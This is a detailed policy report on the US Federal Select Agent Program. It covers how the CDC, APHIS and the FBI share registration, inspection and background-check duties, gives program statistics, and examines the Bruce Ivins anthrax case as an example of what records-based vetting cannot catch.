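# The Federal Select Agent Program: health agencies that license, an FBI that vets, and the question of AI developers

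## What the program is and which agency does what

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two agencies run it jointly: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA). They write the rules, register laboratories and inspect them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks the records of people who want to handle the material. This arrangement dates from 2003. Some people who want the government to license developers of the most capable AI models have since used it as a template.

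A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the program's list. The list includes the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus, and ricin, a poison from castor beans. It also includes threats to farming, such as foot-and-mouth disease virus and *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a bacterium that wilts plants. Congress set the criteria for human pathogens in *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. § 262a), the legal basis for the CDC's half of the program. The Secretary of HHS must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The Secretary must also review the list at least every two years.

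The HHS list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, covers whole organisms as well as genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. It also covers listed agents that someone has genetically modified. Most of the rules don't apply to small amounts of toxin, such as up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin held by a scientist in charge of a project. A laboratory with a weakened strain can apply to have that strain excluded. An asterisk marks the Tier 1 agents, which have stricter security rules because they carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Tier 1 includes anthrax and Ebola but not ricin.

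### How the rules grew

Congress began regulating dangerous biological agents in 1996 with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. In the Act's findings, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (2010), Congress said the government should regulate both the transfer and the possession of such agents, but the controls that followed covered only transfers. A laboratory had to register before it shipped or received a listed agent, but one that already had anthrax and never sent any out did not have to tell the government.

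The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 dealt with people instead of shipments. It defined a class of "restricted persons", which includes anyone with a felony conviction, and made it a crime for them to possess a select agent. But laboratories did not have to submit their employees' names for checking, and the government still had no register of who held which agents.

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107-188*), signed on June 12, 2002, required everyone who held a listed agent to register, whether or not they ever shipped it. Registered laboratories now also had to send the government the names of the people who needed access, so that they could be checked. A parallel statute, the U.S. Code's *Enhancing Controls on Dangerous Biological Agents and Toxins*, gives the Secretary of Agriculture a separate list and includes a subchapter on how the two departments coordinate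 over agents on both lists.

HHS put the law into effect in stages, which it described in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). A first interim rule came out in December 2002. A second, in November 2003, let the agencies grant provisional registration and provisional access while the FBI was still running its checks, and the final rule followed in March 2005. HHS created its part of the Tier 1 category later, in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), as an executive order had directed.

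### How the CDC and APHIS divide the list

The CDC regulates agents that threaten people, and APHIS regulates agents that threaten animals or plants. The two agencies jointly regulate "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals. Anthrax, for example, kills cattle as well as people. In August 2026, the HHS list had 36 entries and the overlap list had eight.

A laboratory deals mainly with one agency. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, a laboratory that wants only human pathogens registers with the CDC, and one that wants only animal or plant pathogens registers with APHIS. A laboratory that wants an overlap agent, or a mixture of these types, may choose either. Whichever agency receives the application becomes the "lead agency", which runs the registration, handles the correspondence and brings in the other agency where needed. At the end of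 2024 the CDC led for 193 registered entities and APHIS for 37. The two jointly oversaw 50 of these 230, because each of the 50 was registered for something that only the non-lead agency regulates.

### From application to access

Suppose a private university wants to start work on the anthrax bacterium. It first appoints a Responsible Official, who answers to the program for compliance. The Code of Federal Regulations requires this official to have the authority to act for the university and to be physically present at the site. Because the bacterium is an overlap agent, the university may apply to either agency. Suppose it picks the CDC. The Responsible Official then submits a form listing the agents, the people who will have access to them, the work and the rooms.

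Before the CDC can register the university, the FBI checks the university itself, the Responsible Official, and anyone who owns or controls the institution. At a private university, "control" means a managerial or executive role over the select agents or over the people who have access to them. Meanwhile, the CDC reviews the form and sends inspectors to see whether the laboratory matches it. If everything is in order, the CDC issues a certificate of registration, which covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities for at most three years. Later changes, such as a new room or a new line of experiments, need an amendment. The two agencies reviewed and approved 960 such amendments in 2024.

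A first registration can take years. The agencies registered seven new entities in 2024. Only one had applied that year, and another had been waiting since 2019.

After registering, the university still has to obtain the anthrax bacterium, usually from another registered laboratory, and the CDC or APHIS must authorize that transfer in advance. The authorization lapses after 30 days. The agencies approved 231 transfers in 2024.

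Now the university hires a new researcher for the project. She cannot touch the bacterium yet, and the route to approval passes through four sets of hands:

1. The university decides whether she has a legitimate need for access. If so, the Responsible Official enters her name in the program's electronic system, which generates an identifying number for her.
2. She fills in an FBI form, and the Responsible Official reviews and signs it. The form and two fingerprint cards go straight to the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, the FBI unit in Clarksburg, West Virginia, whose address stands in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. If the university sends the form to the CDC by mistake, the CDC mails it back.
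3. The FBI unit searches government databases for anything that would bar her. This search is the security risk assessment. The unit reports the result to the CDC.
4. The CDC decides whether to approve her and updates her status in the electronic system.

Because anthrax is a Tier 1 agent, the university must also do its own suitability assessment to judge whether she is reliable before it lets her in. Her approval lasts up to three years. The agencies chose that limit, although the statute allows up to five years between checks.

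Under these rules, people have "access" to an agent if they possess it or could get hold of it, so a technician who can open the freezer has access even if she never opens it. The rule is usually hardest to apply to cleaners and repair workers. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the laboratory can have them cleared through the FBI check, escort them the whole time, add more locks, or move the agents to another registered room while they work.

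### When the health agency must refuse and when it may

The legal core of the division is paragraph (e) of section 262a. Where the text has "the Attorney General" and "the Secretary", the FBI and the CDC act for them in practice. (APHIS applies matching rules to its own agents.)

The FBI's task under this paragraph is narrow. The Attorney General searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases "for the sole purpose" of finding out whether the person falls into one of the categories that Congress listed, and then notifies the Secretary. Whether the researcher is competent, whether she needs the material, and whether the experiment is worth doing are questions for other people. The Secretary then tells the laboratory whether she has access. What the Secretary may decide depends on which category the Attorney General has reported:

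| What the FBI reports | What the CDC does | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a restricted person | Must refuse access, or revoke it | 42 U.S.C. 262a(e)(2)(C); 42 CFR 73.10(g) |
| A federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of a terrorism crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power | May refuse, limit or revoke access, after consulting the Attorney General | 42 U.S.C. 262a(e)(2)(D); 42 CFR 73.10(h)(1) |
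| Neither of these | May still refuse, limit or revoke access if public health and safety require it | 42 CFR 73.10(h)(2) |

The CDC must deny access to a restricted person. Paragraph (e) gives it no power to waive the bar, even for a leading vaccine researcher with an old felony conviction.

Suspicion is enough to put a person in the second category, even without a charge or conviction. But Congress let the Secretary decide whether to deny or limit that person's access, and the Secretary has to consult the Attorney General but does not have to agree. Under the text of the statute, the CDC could approve a scientist whom an intelligence agency suspects of working for a foreign government, even if the FBI objects. It could also give that scientist only limited access. This discretion probably matters little in an ordinary year. All 18 people whom the program turned away in 2024 were restricted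 persons.

An FBI finding can compel a refusal, but the regulations also allow refusal on grounds of public health and safety without one. The CDC can therefore turn down someone whose records are clean, and no FBI finding can compel an approval.

The health side also hears appeals. A person who is denied access or loses it has 180 days to appeal in writing to the Secretary, and stays barred in the meantime if the FBI has identified them as a restricted person. The Secretary, and any court that later reviews the decision, may consider evidence withheld from the appellant if disclosing it could compromise national security or a criminal investigation.

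Congress divided the other powers similarly. The Secretary keeps the list, registers laboratories and inspects them. The Secretary must work with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security on the security requirements for laboratories. The statute also requires the Secretary, but not the Attorney General, to ensure that agents remain available for research and education.

### Which institutions are exempt from vetting

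Government laboratories and state universities are exempt from FBI vetting only as institutions, along with whoever owns or controls them. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary excuse federal, state and local agencies from the check on the applicant itself. The Code of Federal Regulations grants that exemption and counts public accredited academic institutions among the agencies.

The FBI checks the Responsible Official and every person with access to a select agent at state and private universities alike. A dean who supervises select agent work but does not enter the laboratory also goes through the check at a private university, but not at a state one. At the end of 2024, 9,225 access approvals were in force (a few people hold approvals at more than one site), and 3,735 of them, about two in five, belonged to people at federal, state and local government entities.

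### What an inspection examines

The agencies may inspect any registered site without notice and copy its records, though they announce some inspections. They inspect a laboratory before its first registration, usually again at each three-year renewal, and at other times when it adds space or has had compliance problems. Laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, get a separate type of inspection.

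Inspectors check whether freezers lock and whether the public parts of the building are separate from the areas where people store and use the agents. Much of the rest of the inspection is a review of documents. Each laboratory must keep a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan, and must test all of them with drills or exercises at least once a year. It must record who entered which area and when, who has had what training, and where every stored agent is, including who took it out and who put it back. The Responsible Official must also ensure that every registered space is inspected internally each year, and must document the corrections.

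After a visit, inspectors grade what they found. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sets out the scale, which runs from low-risk departures to findings that can stop some or all of a laboratory's work. The program aims to send its final report within 30 business days and urgent findings within 10. Most laboratories then fix the problem. A laboratory with more serious problems can enter a voluntary corrective action plan under close monitoring, and if more is needed, the agencies can suspend or revoke its registration. They can also refer a case for civil penalties, which the statute caps at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization. In 2024 the agencies suspended or revoked no registrations, started one corrective action plan, and referred one laboratory over its inventory and records.

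Congress gave the Secretary the power to inspect and did not mention the Attorney General, so the FBI has no routine part in supervising a laboratory once it has cleared the people who work there. It gets involved again when those people come up for renewal or when something goes wrong. Laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately, and the program passes these reports, along with other security problems, to the FBI. It did so 14 times in 2024, and nine of those notices concerned lost select agents. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as not updating the inventory after using up a vial.

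### The size of the program

At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered entities. Academic institutions made up 36 percent of them, state and local government bodies 29 percent, companies 17 percent, federal laboratories 13 percent and private nonprofits 5 percent. About half, 119, were registered for Tier 1 agents, and only eight had laboratories at biosafety level 4. A total of 8,902 people had a current security risk assessment and approval for access. The agencies carried out 196 inspections during the year, of which the CDC did 119, APHIS did 24 and the two did 53 jointly.

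These figures leave out many people who encounter select agents at work. A hospital laboratory that finds one in a patient's sample does not have to register if it secures the sample, reports the finding, and promptly destroys or transfers the agent. In 2024, the program processed 1,484 reports of agents found in samples. It also received 273 reports of releases, which include any event that exposes a worker. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of these reports. None of the releases made anyone ill.

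The published data for 2025 are more limited. The program issued 164 final inspection reports that year and sent 88 percent of them on time (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026). Nearly all the late reports followed a 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn. The 164 reports are not comparable with the 196 inspections of 2024, because they include seven reports on 2024 inspections and exclude 12 December 2025 inspections whose reports were still pending.

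The number of registered entities may well drop in the next full count because three species of *Brucella*, which cause a disease that people catch from livestock, were removed from the list effective January 16, 2025. Such a drop would be unrelated to safety. In 2024, CDC-led entities registered for these species more often than for any other agents. A laboratory that held nothing else on the list can now keep its cultures without registering, and its staff no longer need the FBI's check.

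## The FBI's background checks: the 2003 backlog and practice since

The analysts in the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) work from records and do not interview applicants or their colleagues. They check each applicant against a list of legal grounds for disqualification, which had eleven entries when the unit opened in April 2003.

### The eleven bars

Eight of the bars came from the USA PATRIOT Act, which makes a restricted person of anyone who:

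1. is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
2. has a conviction for such a crime
3. is a fugitive from justice
4. uses a controlled substance unlawfully
5. is in the United States illegally
6. has a past commitment to a mental institution, or a legal ruling that they are "a mental defective", in the statute's words
7. is a citizen of a country that the State Department lists as a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless they are a permanent resident of the United States
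8. has a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces

The Bioterrorism Act added three more, for anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of:

9. committing a federal crime of terrorism
10. knowing involvement with an organization that engages in terrorism or in intentional crimes of violence
11. being an agent of a foreign power

Most of the first eight rest on a decision that a court, an immigration office or the military has already made about the person, and an analyst can look up the record. An applicant who thinks the record is wrong can answer with another document. Drug use is an exception. Nobody keeps a register of it, so BRAG depends largely on arrests and on what applicants admit. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), someone who has used marijuana in the past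 year fails the check even in a state that has legalized it.

The last three of the eleven bars are based on suspicion. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program for Individuals Requesting Access* (2005) treats all eleven as grounds on which BRAG must restrict a person, but the statute requires refusal only for the first eight.

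The Federal Select Agent Program's list of restricted persons has since grown to include members of terrorist organizations and anyone who acts for a government on the State Department's terrorism list.

### How BRAG checks a person

Applicants first fill out a form, the FD-961, which contains direct questions about most of the disqualifying conditions. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unsure" must attach a statement and any supporting papers. An analyst then runs two kinds of search.

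As of 2024, BRAG compared an applicant's fingerprints with those held by the FBI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Other searches use names and personal details to check criminal histories, outstanding warrants, the no-fly list, records of people who failed the background check for buying a gun, immigration files, police incident reports, and classified FBI databases that include open investigations. Analysts also consult court websites to find out how a case ended, and the legal database Westlaw for the text of state and federal statutes. They need the statutes because a conviction counts only if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison, whatever sentence the person received.

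These searches find only records in databases that the FBI can reach. The mental health records on the FBI's list come from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Defense Department, so they may well miss the psychiatric commitment of someone who never served in the military. The FBI has also lacked records of dishonorable discharges, one of the grounds for barring someone. *Federal Bureau of Investigation Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, the FBI's justification for a revision of the form around 2015, says the bureau was still arranging access to the Pentagon's discharge data, more than a decade after the checks began. The same revision dropped the form's question about dishonorable discharges.

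First-time applicants still had to supply fingerprints on paper cards in 2024. The FBI explained around 2015 that it required cards because its electronic system would have sent the results to the agency that took the prints, not BRAG. Agencies also normally tell the FBI not to keep prints submitted for civil checks, but BRAG needs them kept so that the FBI can match them to a later arrest. An agency that entered the wrong code would have had to fingerprint the applicant again.

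Foreign researchers must be in the United States with a valid visa or permanent residence before BRAG will check them. A work permit alone is not enough. This complicates short visits, but a Responsible Official can ask the program to speed up a case for good cause. The program's examples include a public health emergency and a short visit by a prominent researcher.

BRAG aims to finish each check within 45 days of receiving a complete application. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group* (2009) reported that BRAG had met that target in more than 95 percent of cases since clearing its first backlog. The FBI put the average cost at about $181 per check.

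### The 2003 backlog

The FBI had little time to prepare. The Attorney General gave it the job on January 30, 2003, and the FBI's director assigned the work to the Criminal Justice Information Services Division, BRAG's parent, on March 25. Applications were due 17 days later, on April 11. Laboratories had until November 12 to get everyone cleared, after which nobody could work with a select agent without approval.

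The Justice Department's inspectors examined the backlog after their counterparts at HHS raised concerns about the number of pending cases. They found several causes, only some of which the FBI controlled.

Only 1,108 (11 percent) of the 9,720 applications that BRAG received by November 12 had arrived by the April deadline. Of the 9,720, 3,948 (41 percent) were unusable because they lacked the form, the fingerprint cards or some of the required information, or because the prints were unreadable. BRAG sent thousands of letters asking for the missing material, some of which took months to arrive. At first, applicants also mailed their applications to the CDC or APHIS, which forwarded them to BRAG. The FBI changed the instructions in August 2004 so that applicants wrote to BRAG directly.

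The FBI had started BRAG with 18 temporary specialists borrowed from the office that runs background checks on gun buyers. On October 31, less than two weeks before the deadline, it replaced them with a permanent staff of nine. All nine needed training, and two of them were managers. BRAG's capacity fell from about 1,200 checks a month to about 500.

The staff cut was badly timed, but it cannot explain the whole backlog. Pending cases had already peaked at about 5,800 in August, when BRAG still had its full temporary staff. Even at 1,200 checks a month, BRAG would have completed about 8,400 in seven months, fewer than it received.

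Some cases were also slow because BRAG had to wait for information from others. Many state and local courts kept their records on paper, so an analyst who found an arrest might wait months for a document showing how the case had ended. If an applicant reported a stay in a mental institution, BRAG had to find out whether it was voluntary, and some institutions were reluctant to say. BRAG also relied on immigration officials and the Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force, an FBI unit, to search their databases. According to BRAG, gathering everything for one application could take from two weeks to six months.

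On November 12, 3,855 cases were still pending. That total overstates BRAG's own delay, because 908 of the cases were incomplete and BRAG could not finish them. The FBI considers a case late once BRAG has had a complete application for more than 45 days, and by that definition the backlog was 628.

BRAG had warned the CDC and APHIS that it could not finish the checks in time, so on November 3 they changed their rules to allow provisional access. People could keep working with select agents while BRAG completed their checks, as long as they had submitted a complete application by November 12 and met the other requirements. Provisional access could help up to 2,947 people. The 908 with incomplete applications had to stop working with select agents.

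Provisional access kept laboratories open, but it also let some people handle dangerous pathogens before the FBI had finished checking their backgrounds. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did not report how many of these people later failed. If they failed at the same rate as applicants in general, about 18 would have failed. The number could be higher because applicants with criminal records tended to wait longest.

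BRAG then caught up by June 2004, as it had predicted, with 401 cases pending that month and 305 at the end of the year. The inspectors assessed speed and management, and concluded that the FBI was managing its part of the program effectively. They did not examine whether the CDC and APHIS were keeping restricted persons away from select agents, because that was the responsibility of the health and agriculture departments.

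### The dispute over cleared staff

In October 2003, a month before the deadline, a senior Defense Department official asked the FBI to exempt about 400 of the department's employees whose checks would not be finished in time. The official argued that the FBI's check was redundant because these employees already held security clearances, which the government had granted after background investigations.

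An interagency working group that included the FBI, the CDC and APHIS considered the request. The FBI refused it because the Bioterrorism Act does not allow exemptions for individuals, even those with clearances. But the following month's provisional access rule would have covered any of the 400 who had sent in complete applications.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General went on to ask whether the checks really were redundant. It compared the sources that BRAG searched with those that investigators routinely used for a Top Secret clearance:

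| Source | BRAG's check | Top Secret investigation |
|---|---|---|
| National criminal records and fingerprints | Yes | Yes |
| FBI headquarters' classified case files | Yes | No |
| Foreign Terrorist Tracking Task Force | Yes | No |
| Immigration status and student visa records | Yes | No (citizenship only) |
| Veterans Affairs mental health records | Yes | No |
| State Department terrorist watch list and visa records | Yes | No |
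| Dishonorable discharge records | No | Yes |
| Credit, education and employment history | No | Yes |
| Interviews with the person, spouse and references | No | Yes |

The inspectors took this as support for the FBI's position, and they were right on their narrow question, because a person could hold a Top Secret clearance without anyone having searched the Veterans Affairs records for a bar that Congress had written into law. But the table also shows that clearance investigations covered much that BRAG's check did not. Investigators for a clearance talked to the person and to people who knew them. BRAG's check could establish that someone had no disqualifying record, but it revealed almost nothing else about them.

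Even this was more than most civilian laboratories had done before the Bioterrorism Act. Fewer than half of the country's laboratories had run background checks on staff with access to select agents, and those checks usually covered only basic criminal records. About 80 percent of research institutes and companies had run them, compared with less than 20 percent of state and university laboratories. So the main effect of the FBI's check was probably to set a minimum for universities, where many of the people with access work.

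### Monitoring and renewal

A background check starts to go out of date as soon as an analyst finishes it. In 2005 an assessment was valid for five years, and BRAG reran the fingerprints every three years. The FBI now also monitors people continuously between checks, in two ways.

The first is a service called Rap Back. The FBI keeps each person's fingerprints on file, and if police anywhere in the country arrest that person and submit their prints, the system alerts BRAG. An agency that uses Rap Back can also choose to receive alerts about other events, such as a new warrant or the outcome of a court case. The second is a Homeland Security service in which BRAG enrolls everyone it vets who was born abroad. The service notifies BRAG when someone later submits matching fingerprints to the department's database.

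These alerts track encounters with police and immigration authorities. The FBI's list of Rap Back triggers does not include commitment to a mental institution, and drug use triggers an alert only if it leads to an arrest. BRAG may not learn of either until the next renewal, unless the employer reports it, perhaps after a suitability assessment.

The current three-year term took effect on June 1, 2011, on the advice of a working group that President George W. Bush had set up in January 2009 to review laboratory security. People approved before the change kept their five-year terms. To renew, an applicant emails a new form within the 90 days before the approval expires and normally does not have to give fingerprints again. Renewals made up about 51 percent of applications in fiscal year 2013.

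Moving between laboratories has become easier. According to an FBI web page archived in 2012, a researcher who changed employers had to wait for a new assessment before starting work. Today a person with a current approval at one laboratory can add another laboratory without a new check.

The number of people the FBI monitors is uncertain because its count does not match the Federal Select Agent Program's. In July 2024 the FBI counted 8,721 people under continuous monitoring for the CDC and 2,015 for APHIS, or 10,736 in all. The program counted 8,599 people with approval at the end of 2023 and 8,902 a year later. Multiple approvals explain little of the gap, since counting approvals instead of people raises the program's totals only to 8,940 and 9,225, still at least 1,500 below the FBI's.

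The FBI gave no reason for the difference, but the two counts probably measure different things. The program counts people who are currently allowed to handle select agents, while the FBI counts people whose records it is monitoring. The FBI's figure could include applicants still waiting for a decision, people who have recently left, and university executives who went through the check without needing access. It may also count someone twice if both the CDC and APHIS oversee their laboratory. The FBI also counted 264 active entities, compared with the 230 registered with the program at the end of the year, which suggests that the FBI defines "active" more broadly.

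### Who fails, and who wins on appeal

By the end of 2004 BRAG had completed 12,982 cases. It had cleared 11,830 people and restricted 72, and the other 1,080 applications had ended in withdrawal. The reasons for the restrictions have changed somewhat since then, judging by the Federal Select Agent Program's figures for 2023 and 2024:

| Reason for restriction | April 2003 to December 2004 | 2023 | 2024 |
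|---|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 53 | 8 | 6 |
| Illegal presence in the United States | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Fugitive from justice | 4 | – | – |
| Mental health ruling or commitment | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Unlawful drug use | 3 | – | 3 |
| Under indictment | 2 | – | 1 |
| Agent of a foreign power | 1 | – | – |
| Dishonorable discharge | 1 | – | – |
| **People restricted** | **72** | **17** | **18** |

(Some people fell under more than one bar, so the reasons can add up to more than the number of people. For the first period, the inspectors' text gives 54 felony convictions and their table gives 53.)

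Felonies accounted for about three-quarters of the early cases but well under half of those in 2023 and 2024, when immigration status was almost as common a reason. The table lists no terrorism cases in any of the three periods. BRAG restricted only one person in the table on suspicion, a suspected foreign agent. The recent figures may leave out such cases because they cover only people who meet the criminal code's definition of a restricted person.

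People can appeal, and a few succeed. By January 2005 BRAG had considered 20 appeals and reversed itself in six. It set no limit on how often a person could appeal, and in at least one case it lifted a restriction it had earlier upheld. The appellant generally had to prove the case. Someone with a felony conviction could win by persuading the state or local government to expunge it (remove it from official records). In such appeals BRAG considered only whether the record still existed, not whether the person was trustworthy. The CDC and APHIS could also appeal BRAG's findings, but by early 2005 neither had. Appeals have remained rare. In 2023 three people appealed and one succeeded, and in 2024 all four appeals failed.

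The overall rate of refusal has hardly moved in 20 years:

| Date | Completed checks | People restricted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 12,982 | 72 | 0.55% |
| April 2009 | 30,373 | 190 | 0.63% |
| July 2024 | 88,536 | 500 | 0.56% |

These totals are cumulative and count checks, so a researcher who has renewed several times is counted each time. Leaving out the withdrawn applications raises the 2004 rate to 0.60 percent. By any of these measures, about one check in 170 ends in a restriction.

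That figure leaves out people whom the system deterred, so it doesn't prove that the checks are pointless. Laboratories know what disqualifies a person, and so does anyone who reads the form, so many people who would fail probably never apply, and others may withdraw. If the system deterred every barred person, the refusal rate would be zero.

But the low rate is not evidence of success either, because it would be the same if almost no dangerous people wanted access. The refusals also do not show that BRAG has stopped an attack. Most of those 500 people probably had an old conviction or a visa problem, and nobody has published evidence on how many of them would have misused a pathogen. The more serious uncertainty is whether any of the people who passed were dangerous, since the statistics count someone with a clean record and harmful intentions as an approval unless something else brings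 them to the government's attention.

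## Bruce Ivins and the limits of a records check

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, as solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Ivins had died the week before, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI is right, he worked under these checks for four years after the killings.

### The letters and the investigation

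In September and October 2001 someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores. Two went to U.S. senators and two to media offices in New York. Another probably went to a publisher in Florida, though investigators never found that envelope. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax, half of them by inhaling spores and half through the skin. Five died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman whose mail had probably picked up spores from other letters. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two sorting centers, one for more than two years and the other for more than three.

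The investigation took seven years. For months it focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), where Ivins also worked. Hatfill sued the government for leaking information about him and received a settlement worth $4.6 million, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011).

The evidence against Ivins began with genetics. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Some colonies grown from the spores looked unusual, and researchers traced their odd shapes to particular mutations. The FBI then collected 1,070 samples from the 18 laboratories known to hold the strain and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and laboratory records linked each of them to a flask of spores labelled RMR-1029,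 which Ivins had created in 1997 and kept in a cold room at USAMRIID.

Other people had access to the flask, and Ivins had sent material from it to two outside laboratories, so the genetics could not identify the mailer. The Department of Justice said investigators had ruled out everyone else, and it otherwise relied on circumstantial evidence. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent a total of less than nine hours in his containment laboratory at night or on weekends. He spent 31 night and weekend hours there in September, 16 in October and six in November, and he could not explain the change. He had a habit of driving long distances to mail packages under false names. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, outside the office of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. His anthrax vaccine research, which had been in trouble, revived after the attacks.

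Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins killed himself in July 2008. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

### What remains in dispute

At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the laboratory work and reported in 2011 that the available science could not by itself settle where the mailed spores had come from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not explored that possibility rigorously. The FBI's instructions for preparing samples were also too loose to ensure that all laboratories prepared them the same way. If the mailed spores did originate in the flask, someone must have used material from it to grow at least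 one new batch before the mailing.

The committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the mailer needed or how long the work took. It could have taken two or three days or several months. This weakens the Justice Department's argument that few people other than Ivins could have made such pure spores. It also leaves open whether his extra hours in the laboratory were enough. But the committee did not review the rest of the criminal evidence and took no view on his guilt. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's chair called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated".

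In 2009 a federal judge authorized a second group, nine experts who were mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. They reported in March 2011 that the FBI's case was persuasive. The group was not entirely independent of the FBI. Its chair, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant, and the bureau supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses. The members worked without pay, and Saathoff said that no agency had reviewed or altered the report before they finished it. Some of Ivins's colleagues still maintained that he was innocent.

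Officials acknowledged that the case against Ivins was circumstantial, although the U.S. Attorney in Washington said in 2008 that he could prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, according to Arab News. The evidence is considerable, but no defense lawyer had the chance to challenge it before a jury. The case is relevant to vetting even if Ivins did not mail the letters, because he worked with anthrax for 27 years despite a history of burglary and homicidal threats.

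### The checks he passed

When Ivins joined USAMRIID in 1980, the federal Office of Personnel Management ran the background checks on its staff. He received a "secret" clearance. The behavioral panel thought that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from the clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if anyone had known about it. But David Franz, who commanded the institute in the 1990s, recalled in an interview carried by WUWF (2008) that scientists held clearances mainly to read classified documents and did not need them to work with pathogens. If so, Ivins might have been able to work in the laboratory without a clearance.

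After the letters, everyone at the institute went through a new screening. The Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, as the Associated Press reported in *Panel* (2011), and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. Investigators also began to suspect him in 2004.

Ivins almost certainly passed the FBI's security risk assessment too. The law required one for anyone who handled anthrax after November 2003, except those with provisional access, and the FBI had refused to exempt Defense Department staff who held clearances.

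Accounts differ on when Ivins lost access. The Associated Press reported that the Army barred him from the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, and from all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on "Biological Surety"* (2008) relayed a Washington Post report that he kept his clearance and laboratory access until July 10, 2008. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of access.

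### What the psychiatric records contained

Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978. A therapist who treated him in 2008 wrote in court papers that he had a history of homicidal threats, actions and plans going back to graduate school. The psychiatrist who saw him in 1978 had last treated him two decades before the letters arrived, but she immediately wondered whether he had sent them.

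He left this history off his annual medical forms for USAMRIID. But on his disclosure forms he named a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he joined the institute, and he signed several waivers of his medical privacy. The background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or read her records. According to the Bend Bulletin, FBI agents did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008, about four years after they began to suspect him.

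### Whether any of the eleven bars applied

Ivins broke into sorority houses at least twice. Burglary is usually a felony, but nobody caught him, so BRAG had no indictment or conviction to find.

The mental health bar did not cover Ivins for most of his career either. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explained that the bar does not apply to someone who has depression, sees a psychiatrist voluntarily, or has entered a hospital voluntarily. Ivins was not involuntarily committed until July 2008, in the last weeks of his life.

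It is harder to tell whether the bar for suspected terrorists applied to Ivins. It refers to a list of crimes that includes using a weapon of mass destruction, the charge prosecutors were preparing. On that reading, the bar could have covered Ivins once the FBI reasonably suspected him, and the health agency could then have limited or revoked his access. But in 2009 the FBI described the bar as covering terrorism "transcending national boundaries", and the government's biosecurity advisers complained that it left out domestic terrorism. On their reading, it would not have covered an American suspected of mailing anthrax to other Americans.

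Broader grounds for denying access would still have created a conflict within the FBI. Its investigators were watching Ivins covertly until the autumn of 2007. If they had reported their suspicions and the health agency had then revoked his access, he would have learned that he was a suspect.

So a correct check in 2003 would have cleared Ivins, and probably did. A records check can identify a dangerous person only if a court, a hospital or the police have already identified them. To find a dangerous insider with a clean record, somebody has to talk to people who know the insider or notice how the insider behaves at work.

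### What people around him could have noticed

The behavioral panel blamed Ivins's colleagues as well as the investigators. Many of them saw signs that he was deteriorating in his last months at the institute, such as a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report it. There had been earlier warnings. A few months after the attacks, Ivins tested his building for anthrax without authorization, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and told nobody in charge. The institute also had electronic records of who entered the laboratory at night, which investigators later used to reconstruct his hours.

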